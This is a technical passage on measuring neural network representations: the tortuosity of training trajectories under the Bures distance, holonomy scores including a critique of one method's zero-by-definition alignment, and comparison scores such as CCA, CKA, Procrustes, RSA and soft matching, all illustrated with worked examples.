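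They offer three explanations for the indirect paths:

- The networks may take short paths according to some other distance, one that better reflects how hard it is to compute one representation from another.
- Training may fail to find efficient paths.
- The architecture may rule out more direct paths.

Lange and colleagues argue that the last explanation must be at least partly true, because the space of representations generally has more dimensions than a block has parameters. With their 1,000 test images, the sphere has about 500,000 dimensions, so a block can reach only a small part of it in one step.

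### What the shortest path would require

The formula for the shortest path gives another reason to doubt that indirect paths are inefficient. If Ω is the distance between X and Y, the point a fraction t of the way along the arc is

G(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) · G̃_X + sin(tΩ) · G̃_Y] / sin Ω.

This is a weighted sum of two Gram matrices. A layer has such a Gram matrix if it contains the units of both representations, with each set scaled by a constant. In the example above, the direct path goes through a layer with both a brightness unit and a kind unit.

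In a network that followed the shortest path from pixels to labels, each successive hidden layer would therefore hold a weaker copy of the image and a stronger copy of the correct label. A linear readout could extract the label from the first hidden layer. A network that needs several layers to compute the label can't follow this path, however efficient it is.

This supports the first of the three explanations. Arc length measures how much the relations between inputs change, and a small change of this kind can be hard to compute. Lange and colleagues also argue that a true measure of difficulty would probably not be symmetric, because a function can be easier to compute than its inverse.

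Lange and colleagues also found indirect, jagged paths with distances that first rotate one layer onto the other, and with another distance between matrices, so the result does not depend only on the choice of Gram matrices. But none of these distances measures computational difficulty, so their agreement does not show which explanation is right.

### Covariance states during training

Krishnagopal represents each state in a trajectory across checkpoints as a covariance matrix whose rows and columns are labelled by unit. Krishnagopal divides the matrix by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) so that the total variance is 1. For example, the state diag(0.9, 0.1) describes two uncorrelated units that carry 90 and 10 per cent of the variance.

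The distance between two states ρ and σ is the Bures distance:

d(ρ, σ) = √(2 − 2F), where F = Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ).

The square roots are matrix square roots, and Tr is the trace. For diagonal matrices, F is the sum of √(ρᵢσᵢ) over the units. Moving from diag(0.9, 0.1) to diag(0.5, 0.5) gives F = 0.67 + 0.22 = 0.89 and a distance of 0.46. The largest possible distance is √2 (about 1.41), which occurs when the two states share no direction of variation.

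Path length is the sum of the Bures distances between successive checkpoints. The distance between the first and last checkpoints cannot exceed 1.41, so a path much longer than this always has high tortuosity.

Krishnagopal chose the Bures distance because it also measures how sensitive a layer is to small changes in its input. In one test, a network classified inputs with eight coordinates, of which only two mattered. Before training, those two accounted for 22 per cent of the sensitivity, close to the 25 per cent expected if all eight counted equally. After training they accounted for 93 per cent.

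### Combining more factors makes the path less direct

The main experiment tested whether tortuosity depends on how many factors a network must combine. Each input was ten random numbers, and the network had to tell whether an even or odd number of the first k were positive, so there were two output classes for every k. The answer depends on one number's sign when k = 1 and on four signs when k = 4, and changing any one of those signs changes the answer.

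Krishnagopal stopped training when validation accuracy reached 75 per cent. Average tortuosity over ten runs rose from 1.01 for one factor to 4.18 for four, and tended to rise with k in every run.

This comparison matches accuracy but not training time. The one-factor networks stopped after an average of 1.9 updates, and a path with a single step has a tortuosity of exactly 1. Krishnagopal therefore repeated the experiment with the same number of updates for every task:

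| Factors combined | Average updates to reach 75% | Tortuosity at 75% | Tortuosity after 20 updates | Tortuosity after 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 175.3 | 4.18 | 1.97 | 5.14 |

The overall trend remains, so training time does not explain it. The gap between two and three factors is small throughout and nearly disappears after 60 updates (2.29 and 2.28).

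After 20 updates, the four-factor networks already had the least direct paths, although they needed 175 updates on average to reach 75 per cent accuracy. At least some of their extra tortuosity therefore comes from searching for a solution, and may have little to do with combining four factors. Comparing them with networks trained on random labels would show how indirect the path gets when a task is hard but has no factors to combine.

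The trend also appeared in convolutional networks. With rendered shapes from the dSprites dataset, mean tortuosity rose from 3.01 to 4.93 to 7.13 as the number of factors rose from one to three. In another test, each input was three CIFAR-10 photographs side by side, and the factors were whether each showed an animal or a vehicle. Krishnagopal compared these networks at roughly 70 per cent accuracy, where mean tortuosity was 1.54, 4.41 and 8.13 for one, two and three factors. Tortuosity increased with the number of factors in all five runs, but the three-factor values ranged from 4.4 to 13.9. The distance from start to end hardly changed between tasks, so nearly all the increase came from longer paths.

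Tortuosity also depends on the training method, so comparisons between tasks should use the same optimiser. On one four-class task, networks trained to the same validation accuracy had a mean tortuosity of 2.08 with plain gradient descent and 2.66 with Adam. A method Krishnagopal designed to limit changes in the representation lowered the mean to 1.90, although it took more updates than Adam.

### Tortuosity predicts later drift

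Krishnagopal then tested whether the path contains information that its endpoints don't. The test used 120 new runs, 30 on each of four tasks, in which networks had to identify the signs of one to four numbers. After 180 passes through the data, Krishnagopal computed each network's tortuosity and then trained it for another 30 passes. The network's drift was the Bures distance it covered in those 30 passes.

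Among networks with the same task, drift was 0.87 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in tortuosity. Tortuosity also predicted how far the state moved after small random changes to the weights, with a coefficient of 0.51. The distance between the first and last states predicted neither outcome.

This shows that tortuosity is more informative than displacement, but displacement is a weak baseline. A network whose representation still changes quickly late in training has usually followed a long path already and will usually drift further. The distance covered in the last 30 passes before the cut-off might therefore predict drift just as well. If it did, the result would show that fast-changing networks keep changing, and the shape of the earlier path would add little.

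### Covariance matrices need a shared basis

Krishnagopal's measure is invariant when the same rotation acts at every checkpoint, but separate changes of basis at different checkpoints can alter it greatly. For example, swapping the two units of a layer in the state diag(0.9, 0.1) at one checkpoint, and adjusting the outgoing weights to match, changes the state to diag(0.1, 0.9) without changing the function the network computes. The two states have F = 2√0.09 = 0.6 and a Bures distance of √0.8, or about 0.89.

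For comparison, the four-factor networks moved an average of 0.89 from their initial state over 300 updates. Relabeling the neurons can therefore appear to change a network as much as training does.

This problem arises when we compare checkpoints from different runs, which lack the continuity of a single run. The method also can't follow a path across layers of different widths, because their covariance matrices have different sizes.

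Covariance matrices have a second weakness, which also affects single runs. They record how much the units vary, but not which inputs make them vary. Suppose a layer's only active unit responds to brightness at one checkpoint and to animals versus vehicles at the next. The layer's covariance state is diag(1, 0) both times, so the Bures distance is 0, even though the layer now represents something different.

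Gram matrices give the opposite result in both cases. The table shows the Bures distance for each kind of matrix, with the Gram matrices also centred and divided by their trace:

| Change between two checkpoints | Distance between covariance matrices | Distance between Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Two units with 90% and 10% of the variance swap places | 0.89 | 0 |
| The only active unit switches from brightness to kind | 0 | 1.41 |

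A path of covariance matrices and a path of Gram matrices can have very different lengths for the same training run. If training gradually rotates a layer's activations and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the covariance matrices change but the Gram matrices don't. Krishnagopal's experiments would be worth repeating with Gram matrices to see how much of the tortuosity comes from such rotations.

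One of Krishnagopal's checks replaces the Bures distance with √(1 − CKA), but this distance may still depend on the order of the units. The four tasks stayed in the same order in nine out of ten runs. The appendix describes computing the distance from the same covariance states, and a normalised overlap between covariance matrices changes when the units are reordered, unlike the usual CKA, which compares Gram matrices.

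### Bures distance between Gram matrices is Procrustes distance

Another way to avoid unit labels is to rotate one representation onto the other before comparing them. The distance that remains after the best rotation is the Procrustes distance:

min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

Krishnagopal notes that in 2024 Harvey, Larsen and Williams connected this kind of alignment with the Bures distance between Gram matrices. A short calculation shows that the distance after alignment equals the Bures distance.

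Suppose that X and Y are centred and scaled so that the squares of their entries add up to 1. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ).

The best rotation makes the last trace as large as possible, and its maximum is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions.)

Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the two Gram matrices. The quantity F in their Bures distance is the sum of the singular values of √K√L. If we add columns of zeros where needed to match sizes, √K is a rotation of X and √L is a rotation of Y. Rotations don't change singular values, so F is also the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, and both squared distances are 2 − 2F.

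We can therefore calculate the same path length either by aligning each representation with the next or by comparing Gram matrices without alignment. Both methods give the same length even if each layer or checkpoint is rotated differently. Comparing Gram matrices is convenient when there are few inputs and many units, and alignment is convenient in the opposite case.

Neither version is invariant if units are rescaled separately. For trajectories across checkpoints, the affine-invariant distance, which Lange and colleagues also tested, can remove this dependence if we apply it to covariance matrices. The distance between covariance matrices A and B is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B. If the same invertible linear map M acts on the units at both checkpoints, A becomes MᵀAM and B becomes MᵀBM. A⁻¹B then becomes M⁻¹A⁻¹BM, which has the same eigenvalues,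 so the distance does not change.

For example, the distance from diag(0.9, 0.1) to diag(0.5, 0.5) is 1.71. Doubling the second unit's activations multiplies its variance by four at both checkpoints, and the distance is still 1.71. The distance stays the same only if the matrices are not divided by their trace and the same map is applied at every checkpoint. It also gives directions with tiny variance as much weight as the main ones, and it becomes infinite if the activations stop varying along any direction.

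### Rotation around a closed loop

Alignments made between neighbouring points one by one may not agree with each other. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the ground, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. On a flat surface, its direction would be unchanged. The net rotation around a closed loop is called holonomy, and it measures the curvature of the region inside the loop.

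Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, propose a version for neural networks. They take an image, change it slightly in twelve steps that end where they began, and record one layer's activations at each step. Between each pair of successive images, they look for the rotation that best aligns the activations around the first image with those around the second. Multiplying these rotations gives a matrix H. Their score is

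h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p),

where I is the identity matrix and p is the number of units. The score is 0 if the rotations cancel completely and can never exceed 1.

If all activations are rotated by the same U, H becomes UHUᵀ and the score does not change. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also prove that whitening the activations first makes the score invariant under all invertible linear maps. That invariance would make the score unusually robust for a measure of curvature.

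### The score is zero by definition

The alignment step does not work as intended. For each pair of images, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis take the midpoint between the two activation vectors and find the activations nearest to it in a fixed pool of examples. They then use these activations, with the same centre, for both sides of the alignment, so Xᵢ = Yᵢ in the paper's notation.

The rotation that best aligns a set of points with itself is the identity matrix, so every step gives the identity, and so does the product of the steps. Apart from rounding errors, h is therefore 0 for every network and every loop. The equation appears in both the main text and the appendix's step-by-step algorithm, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis keep it in the version published at ICLR 2026.

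Their proof that linear networks have zero holonomy has the same problem. It relies on the two sets being equal, which is true for any network, and never uses linearity. The invariance proofs are correct, but any constant is also invariant.

The reported values are mostly consistent with rounding errors. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural network software uses by default, rounds each number by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value.

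| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| The same image repeated at every point of the loop | 3.08 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Very small loops in the same network | 2.37 to 2.45 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network with its nonlinear functions removed (appendix) | 3.32 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 networks from four training methods | 3.04 to 4.74 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Second hidden layer of a digit classifier | 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small convolutional network with pooling | 2.99 × 10⁻⁴ |

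Repeating the same image should score exactly zero, but it scored higher than real loops. The network without nonlinear functions scored within the range of the trained CIFAR-10 networks, although the main text gives a much lower 9.57 × 10⁻⁹ for this kind of test. The score rose from 3.51 to 4.70 × 10⁻⁷ when loops had 24 points instead of 6. Multiplying more matrices adds more rounding error, whereas a true rotation would converge to a fixed value.

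The largest value in the table is harder to explain. In the same comparison, a network that responds almost equally to shifted images scored 8.41 × 10⁻⁷, about 350 times less. If the activations hardly vary in some directions, rounding errors can affect the best rotation much more in those directions. Repeating the calculation in higher precision would show whether this is the cause.

Rounding errors also depend on the data, so they can differ systematically between networks, which could explain why the score appeared to be related to robustness. Across the four training methods, the score's correlation with accuracy on deliberately altered images was about 0.94. But when Sevetlidis and Pavlidis controlled for accuracy on ordinary images in 20 individual runs, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.28 for two kinds of attack, and neither was statistically significant. One of the four methods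 also produced strange results, with 12 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 68 per cent on altered ones.

These objections apply to the method as Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe it. Their code could construct the two sets differently, and the scores would then need another explanation. When they chose separate neighbours for the two images, the score rose to 0.22. They treat this as an error caused by mismatched points, which is reasonable because a rotation between two unrelated sets of examples gives little information about the network.

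A working version would need two different sets with matching points. For example, one could apply the same small changes to both images and align the resulting activations. After centring, these sets would be identical in a linear network but would generally differ in a nonlinear one.

### Holonomy in a language model

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) uses the network's derivatives instead of neighbouring examples. Richards moves an activation vector around a small circle in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after one block and measures the effect after the next block. At each point on the circle, the derivatives give the next block's transformation of the two directions that span the circle's plane. Richards fits each transformed pair of directions to the pair at the next point and multiplies the results around the circle.

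These pairs differ from point to point, so the method can detect curvature. The rotation around a small loop should be proportional to the loop's area, and therefore to the square of its radius. In a check on eight loops, the rotation grew as the radius raised to a power between 1.989 and 2.005, close to the expected 2.

The measurement also passes the test for this architecture. If we rotate the residual stream and the chosen directions together, the fits between successive pairs stay the same. Doubling the scale of the whole stream leaves the measured rotation unchanged but quadruples the area of the loop, so the rotation per unit area falls to a quarter. The ratio of rotation per unit area between two planes in the same model doesn't change, and Richards bases the main comparison on such ratios.

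Richards predicted that holonomy would be larger in planes that were more meaningful to the model. Richards used a sparse autoencoder to find the directions active in a given text, then compared planes spanned by two active directions with planes spanned by one active and one inactive direction. Over 390 texts, the planes with two active directions had about 26 per cent less holonomy, the opposite of the prediction. Richards had fixed the hypothesis and the analysis in advance, so the reversal does not come from picking a favourable analysis afterwards.

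The cause of the difference is less clear. The fits between successive pairs can stretch and shear as well as rotate, and differences in this overall distortion accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. The active directions were also chosen for their strength, so the result could reflect only how strongly the model uses a direction rather than its meaning.

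## Comparing two representations: CCA, RSA, CKA and Procrustes

Two separately trained networks have no units in common, so a score that compares them has to allow a separate change of basis in each. Klabunde and colleagues list more than thirty such scores. Most either fit one representation to the other or compare tables of relations between inputs. The scores differ in which changes of basis leave them unchanged, so the same pair of networks can be similar by one score and dissimilar by another.

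Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two systems for the same inputs. All the scores below except RSA first subtract each unit's mean over the inputs, which removes constant shifts.

As an example, suppose that a system with two units responds to four inputs with (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second system stretches the first unit threefold, which gives (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A third rotates the original by 45 degrees. Compared with the original system, they score:

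| Score | First unit stretched | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression (R²) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine similarity | 0.89 | 1 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance and rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
| RSA with cosine distance and rank correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Matching of single units (mean correlation) | 1 | 0.71 |

### CCA finds the best-matching combinations of units

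Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until X or Y has no independent combinations left.

To find all the pairs at once, we first replace X with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), whose columns are uncorrelated and have length 1, and do the same for Y. The canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are then the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. The usual score is their mean, or the mean of their squares.

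In the example, XᵀX is diag(2, 2) and YᵀY is diag(18, 2). The first step divides the stretched unit by √18 and the unstretched original by √2. This makes the two systems identical, so both correlations are 1. An invertible linear map doesn't change the set of weighted sums that a system's units can form, so CCA is invariant to all such maps.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA ignore fewer maps

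CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the main ones. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reduces this problem by keeping only the largest principal components of each representation, usually enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, before applying CCA.

The paper's abstract describes the method as invariant to affine transformations, which are invertible linear maps plus constant shifts. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out that this holds only if the map does not change which subspace the method keeps. For example, SVCCA gives a score of 1 when we compare the original two-unit system with a one-unit system that copies the original's second unit. Stretching the original's first unit tenfold raises its share of the variance to 100/101, or 99.01 per cent, so SVCCA drops the second unit and the score falls to 0. Rotations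 avoid this problem because they preserve the principal components' variances and their values over the inputs.

Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean of the correlations. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced it to separate signal from noise. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical combination of X's units, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of activations of unit j, the score is

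Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

The absolute values make the weights depend on the unit axes. For example, we can compare the stretched system with one whose two units respond to the four inputs with (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, both weights are 4, and the score is 0.50. Rotating the stretched system by 18 degrees lowers the score to 0.42 in one direction and raises it to 0.58 in the other.

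Projection-weighted CCA survives permutations, because a permutation only changes the order of the terms in each weight, although Klabunde and colleagues also mark it as failing under permutations in their overview table. The score also treats the two systems differently, because the weights use only X's units. Any invertible linear map of Y therefore leaves the score unchanged.

Replacing the absolute values with squares and squaring the correlations removes the dependence on the axes. Kornblith and colleagues show that the result is the R² of a linear regression.

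### Linear regression treats its two sides differently

Linear regression predicts each unit of X from a weighted sum of Y's units. The score is the fraction of X's total variance that the predictions explain:

R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖².

Here and below, double bars around a matrix denote the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score depends on Y only through Q_Y, so it stays the same under every invertible linear map of the predictor. For the target, this holds only for rotations and uniform rescaling.

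A system containing only the first unit explains half the variance of the original two-unit system, because both units vary equally. It explains 18/20, or 90 per cent, of the variance of the stretched system. In reverse, either two-unit system predicts the single unit perfectly. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) object to regression scores because of this asymmetry, arguing that the similarity of two networks should not depend on which one we predict.

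Researchers who predict brain activity from a network's activations usually penalize large weights. Units with small-scale activations need larger weights to have the same effect on the prediction, so the penalty limits them more. The score therefore also depends on how the network's activations are stretched.

### Why CCA says nothing when units outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations with linearly independent activation vectors. Suppose X and Y are two such representations, with n inputs and p ≥ n units each. If applying an invertible linear map to the first argument of a score s never changes its value, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third representation Z.

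The proof constructs a map from X to Y. Because X's rows are independent, we can add p − n rows to make an invertible square matrix X′, and extend Y to Y′ the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With two inputs and three units, for instance, X could have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and Y the rows (5, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2). The matrix with rows (5, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) is invertible and turns X into Y, regardless of what the networks had learned.

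CCA reaches this point with one fewer unit, because subtracting the means removes one dimension. With four inputs, any two systems that still have three independent units after centring have a CCA score of 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a score that is invariant only to rotations, because rotations don't change the distances between inputs.

### Linear CKA weights each match by its variance

The arccosine of linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) served Lange and colleagues as the distance between layers. With centred activations, the score is

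CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. We can therefore compute the score from unit-by-unit or input-by-input tables, whichever are smaller. For the stretched system, YᵀX is diag(6, 2), and the score is (36 + 4) / (√8 · √328) = 0.78.

Principal components make the relation to CCA visible. Let uᵢ be the values of X's i-th principal component over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ the sum of its squared values before scaling. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. If p is the smaller number of units, then

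mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p,

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²).

Both scores measure how well the components align, but CKA gives more weight to those with high variance. A rotation leaves the components' values and variances unchanged, and a uniform rescaling cancels between numerator and denominator, so neither affects CKA. A stretch along one direction changes the relative variances, which changes the CKA score. In the example, the components align perfectly, and CKA is below 1 only because X's variances are 2 and 2 while Y's are 18 and 2.

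A nonlinear version of CKA replaces each inner product in the Gram matrix with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activation vectors. Rotations preserve d, so they don't change this version's score either. Uniform rescaling leaves the score unchanged only if σ scales in proportion to the activations, which Kornblith and colleagues ensure by setting σ to a fraction of the median distance.

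### Procrustes and the family of shape metrics

The singular values of XᵀY, which determine the Procrustes distance, also give a similarity score:

cosine similarity = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖).

For the stretched system, the singular values are 6 and 2, so the score is 8 / (2 · √20) = 0.89. CKA uses the squares of the same singular values in its numerator, which is one reason the two scores differ. If we first scale both matrices to length 1, the remaining distance is √(2 − 2 · 0.89) = 0.46. Without that scaling, the distance also depends on the overall size of the activations.

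The Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between Gram matrices. Similarly, this score equals the normalised Bures similarity, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams prove in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023). Reporting the score and the similarity as separate evidence therefore counts one result twice.

Williams and colleagues generalise the method. They choose a set G of permitted alignments and define the distance between two representations as the smallest angle that an alignment in G can achieve:

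θ(X, Y) = min over T in G of arccos( ⟨X, YT⟩ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖) ),

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. G has to consist of rotations, include the inverse of each member, and include any two members applied in sequence. These conditions guarantee that the distance is the same in both directions and that a detour through a third network is never shorter than the direct route. Clustering methods rely on the second property, which many similarity scores lack.

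If G contains all rotations, the result is the Procrustes angle, which is 27 degrees for the stretched system. If G contains only permutations, the distance is based on matching single units. G can't contain all invertible linear maps, because stretches change distances, but whitening both representations before rotating them makes the result invariant to those maps too. CCA is equivalent to this whitening followed by Procrustes alignment, and the paper's *Supplementary Information* shows that the resulting cosine similarity is exactly the mean canonical correlation.

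Partial whitening connects the two. With centred activations, it replaces X with

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)),

where α = 1 gives ordinary Procrustes and α = 0 gives CCA. The stretched system's similarity is 0.89 at α = 1, 0.94 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 0. Intermediate values of α have a side effect, because the formula adds a term that grows with the activations to one that doesn't. If we multiply all the stretched system's activations by ten, the score at α = 0.5 falls from 0.94 to 0.90. RMSNorm transformers permit exactly this rescaling of the residual stream, so a researcher who uses partial whitening there should first scale each matrix to a standard size.

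For convolutional layers, we must also decide how to arrange the activations in a matrix. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with several channels at each, and it applies the same weights at every position, so a change of basis has to transform the channels in the same way everywhere. If we flatten the grid into one long row per input, a rotation can also mix positions. Williams and colleagues use images of digits to show that a representation and a copy with its positions scrambled are equivalent under scores computed this way. Giving each position its own row, with only the channels as columns, prevents this and reduces the computation.

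### RSA's invariance depends on its distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers estimate an activity pattern for each input, compute the distance between every pair of patterns, compare the resulting table of distances with another system's table, and estimate the uncertainty of the result. They often compare the tables using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

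In the original example system, the two pairs of opposite inputs are 2 apart and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. The stretch moves one opposite pair to 6 apart, leaves the other at 2, and moves the remaining four pairs to 3.16. The two opposite pairs tied for the highest rank before the stretch, but afterward one ranks highest and the other lowest, so their contributions cancel and the rank correlation is 0. The CKA score for the same two systems is 0.78.

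RSA uses the units' activations only to compute distances between patterns, so any map that preserves those distances preserves the score. Rotations don't change Euclidean distance, and the comparison step removes the effect of uniform rescaling. Neither rotation nor uniform rescaling changes cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns. With cosine distance, the stretched system scores 1, but only because all four patterns lie along the axes and the stretch therefore changes only their lengths. A threefold stretch along the diagonal gives a score of 0.87.

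Correlation distance, by contrast, can change under rotation. It equals 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns across the units, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes it as the most used distance in RSA. The patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, so their distance is 1.5. A rotation can turn them into (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6, which have a correlation of 0 and a distance of 1.

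*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes that correlation distance is cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's mean across the units. This subtraction removes the pattern's component along the all-ones direction. A general rotation moves other parts of the pattern into that direction, so it can change the correlation distance. The only rotations that leave correlation distance unchanged for all patterns are those that fix or reverse the all-ones vector, and these include every permutation.

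Like correlation distance, LayerNorm subtracts each activation vector's mean, and it permits the same rotations that leave correlation distance unchanged. Correlation distance therefore survives the rotations that GPT-2's architecture permits in the residual stream, and it discards the mean, which the model never uses. An RMSNorm model permits any rotation of the stream, and some of these rotations change correlation distance.

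Published sources disagree about whether RSA is rotation-invariant. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, list it among the rotation-invariant measures, which is true only for some distances. Klabunde and colleagues' main table marks RSA as not rotation-invariant, but a table in their appendix lists Pearson correlation as rotation-invariant. The example above supports the main table. Klabunde and colleagues also describe correlation distance as unchanged by constant shifts, but adding 1 to the first unit for both inputs turns the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) into (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and reduces their distance from 1.5 to 0.5.

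The name RSA can confuse readers because papers use it with different distance measures. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) defines RSA with Euclidean distance, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives correlation and cosine distance as examples. Both use Spearman's correlation.

RSA can also have the widest invariance, to all invertible linear maps, if it uses Mahalanobis distance. This measures the difference between two patterns relative to a covariance matrix Σ, as the square root of (r₁ − r₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r₁ − r₂). Neuroscientists usually estimate Σ from measurement noise. If an invertible linear map acts on the patterns and we estimate Σ again from the transformed data, the change in Σ cancels the change in the patterns. For a network without noise, we could instead use the covariance of its activations across inputs, which amounts to whitening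 and would give the stretched system a score of 1.

### When RSA and CKA coincide

Neuroscientists mostly use RSA and machine learning researchers mostly use CKA, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that one version of RSA is the same as linear CKA. This version makes a table of squared Euclidean distances for each representation, centres each table by subtracting its row and column means, and then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long vectors.

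The reason is short. If K is the Gram matrix, the squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both. The centred distance table is therefore −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine similarity.

For the stretched system, the squared distances give a cosine similarity of 0.84 without centring and 0.78 with it, the same as linear CKA.

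Leaving out the centring inflates low scores. Suppose one system gives inputs A and B identical activations and places C elsewhere, while another separates A from B and places C exactly halfway between them. The squared distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are proportional to (0, 1, 1) in the first system and (4, 1, 1) in the second. The cosine similarity between these two distance vectors is 1/3, although the linear CKA between the systems is 0. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane scores below 1/3 without centring, but leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

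The result extends to the nonlinear CKA described above, which matches a form of RSA that flattens large distances. It also covers correlation distance, because this is half the squared Euclidean distance between patterns standardised across units. RSA with correlation distance, centring and cosine comparison is therefore linear CKA on standardised patterns, and it still depends on the axes.

The proof does not cover rank correlation, which Williams excludes because it is hard to analyse, and the scores of 0 and 0.78 for the stretched system show how much the two methods can differ. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe another way to reach the same equivalence. Distances that share an input have correlated errors, and a version of cosine similarity that corrects for these correlations equals linear CKA if the measurement noise is independent and identically distributed.

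### Matching single units ignores permutations but not rotations

A matching score measures whether two networks have similar individual units, which rotation-invariant scores cannot do. If the networks have the same number of units, we can find the permutation P that minimises ‖X − YP‖. Trying every permutation is feasible only for tiny layers, but this is a standard assignment problem, and known algorithms solve it in time proportional to the cube of the number of units.

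Networks of different widths have no one-to-one matching. Khosla and Williams therefore let each unit divide its match among several partners. Every unit in X has a total weight of 1/N_X to distribute, and every unit in Y has to receive 1/N_Y, where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of units. With Pᵢⱼ as the weight that connects unit i in X to unit j in Y, the soft matching score is

max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

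If the two widths are equal, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. In the example, the stretch leaves both units' correlations at 1. After the 45-degree rotation, each new unit mixes the two old ones equally, so the best matching has an average correlation of 0.71.

Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so the score is invariant to positive per-unit scalings as well as permutations. These are also the symmetries of a ReLU layer. The distance version compares the activations themselves, so it changes when units are scaled separately. Neither version is invariant to the sign flips possible in a tanh layer, which leave the network's output unchanged but can turn a correlation of 1 into −1. Using absolute correlations would fix that.

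A simpler method pairs each unit in X with its most similar unit in Y, even if several units choose the same partner. Khosla and Williams show that this misleads, using two networks of three units that have nothing in common and a third network that contains all six units. Both small networks score 1 against the large one, although they score 0 against each other. Soft matching gives 0.5 for each comparison with the large network, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

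Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether separately trained networks converge on similar units. They gradually rotated a layer from one network from its original axes to a random set, and matched it to another network's layer at each stage. Similarity was highest at the original axes and fell steadily with the rotation. This held for early and late layers of ResNet20 networks with different random starting weights. It also held between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

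The result is compatible with the weak unit matches that Brown and colleagues found, because units can match poorly and still match better than they would after a random rotation. In that study, units in untrained networks often matched better than those in trained ones, so rotation might also reduce agreement in networks that have learned nothing. Repeating the rotation test on untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from learning.

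In a second application, Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with human brain scans of responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear regression ranked the classifiers similarly in three visual pathways. By contrast, soft matching showed that convolutional networks matched the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than transformers did. It also showed that all the classifiers matched that pathway better than the other two.

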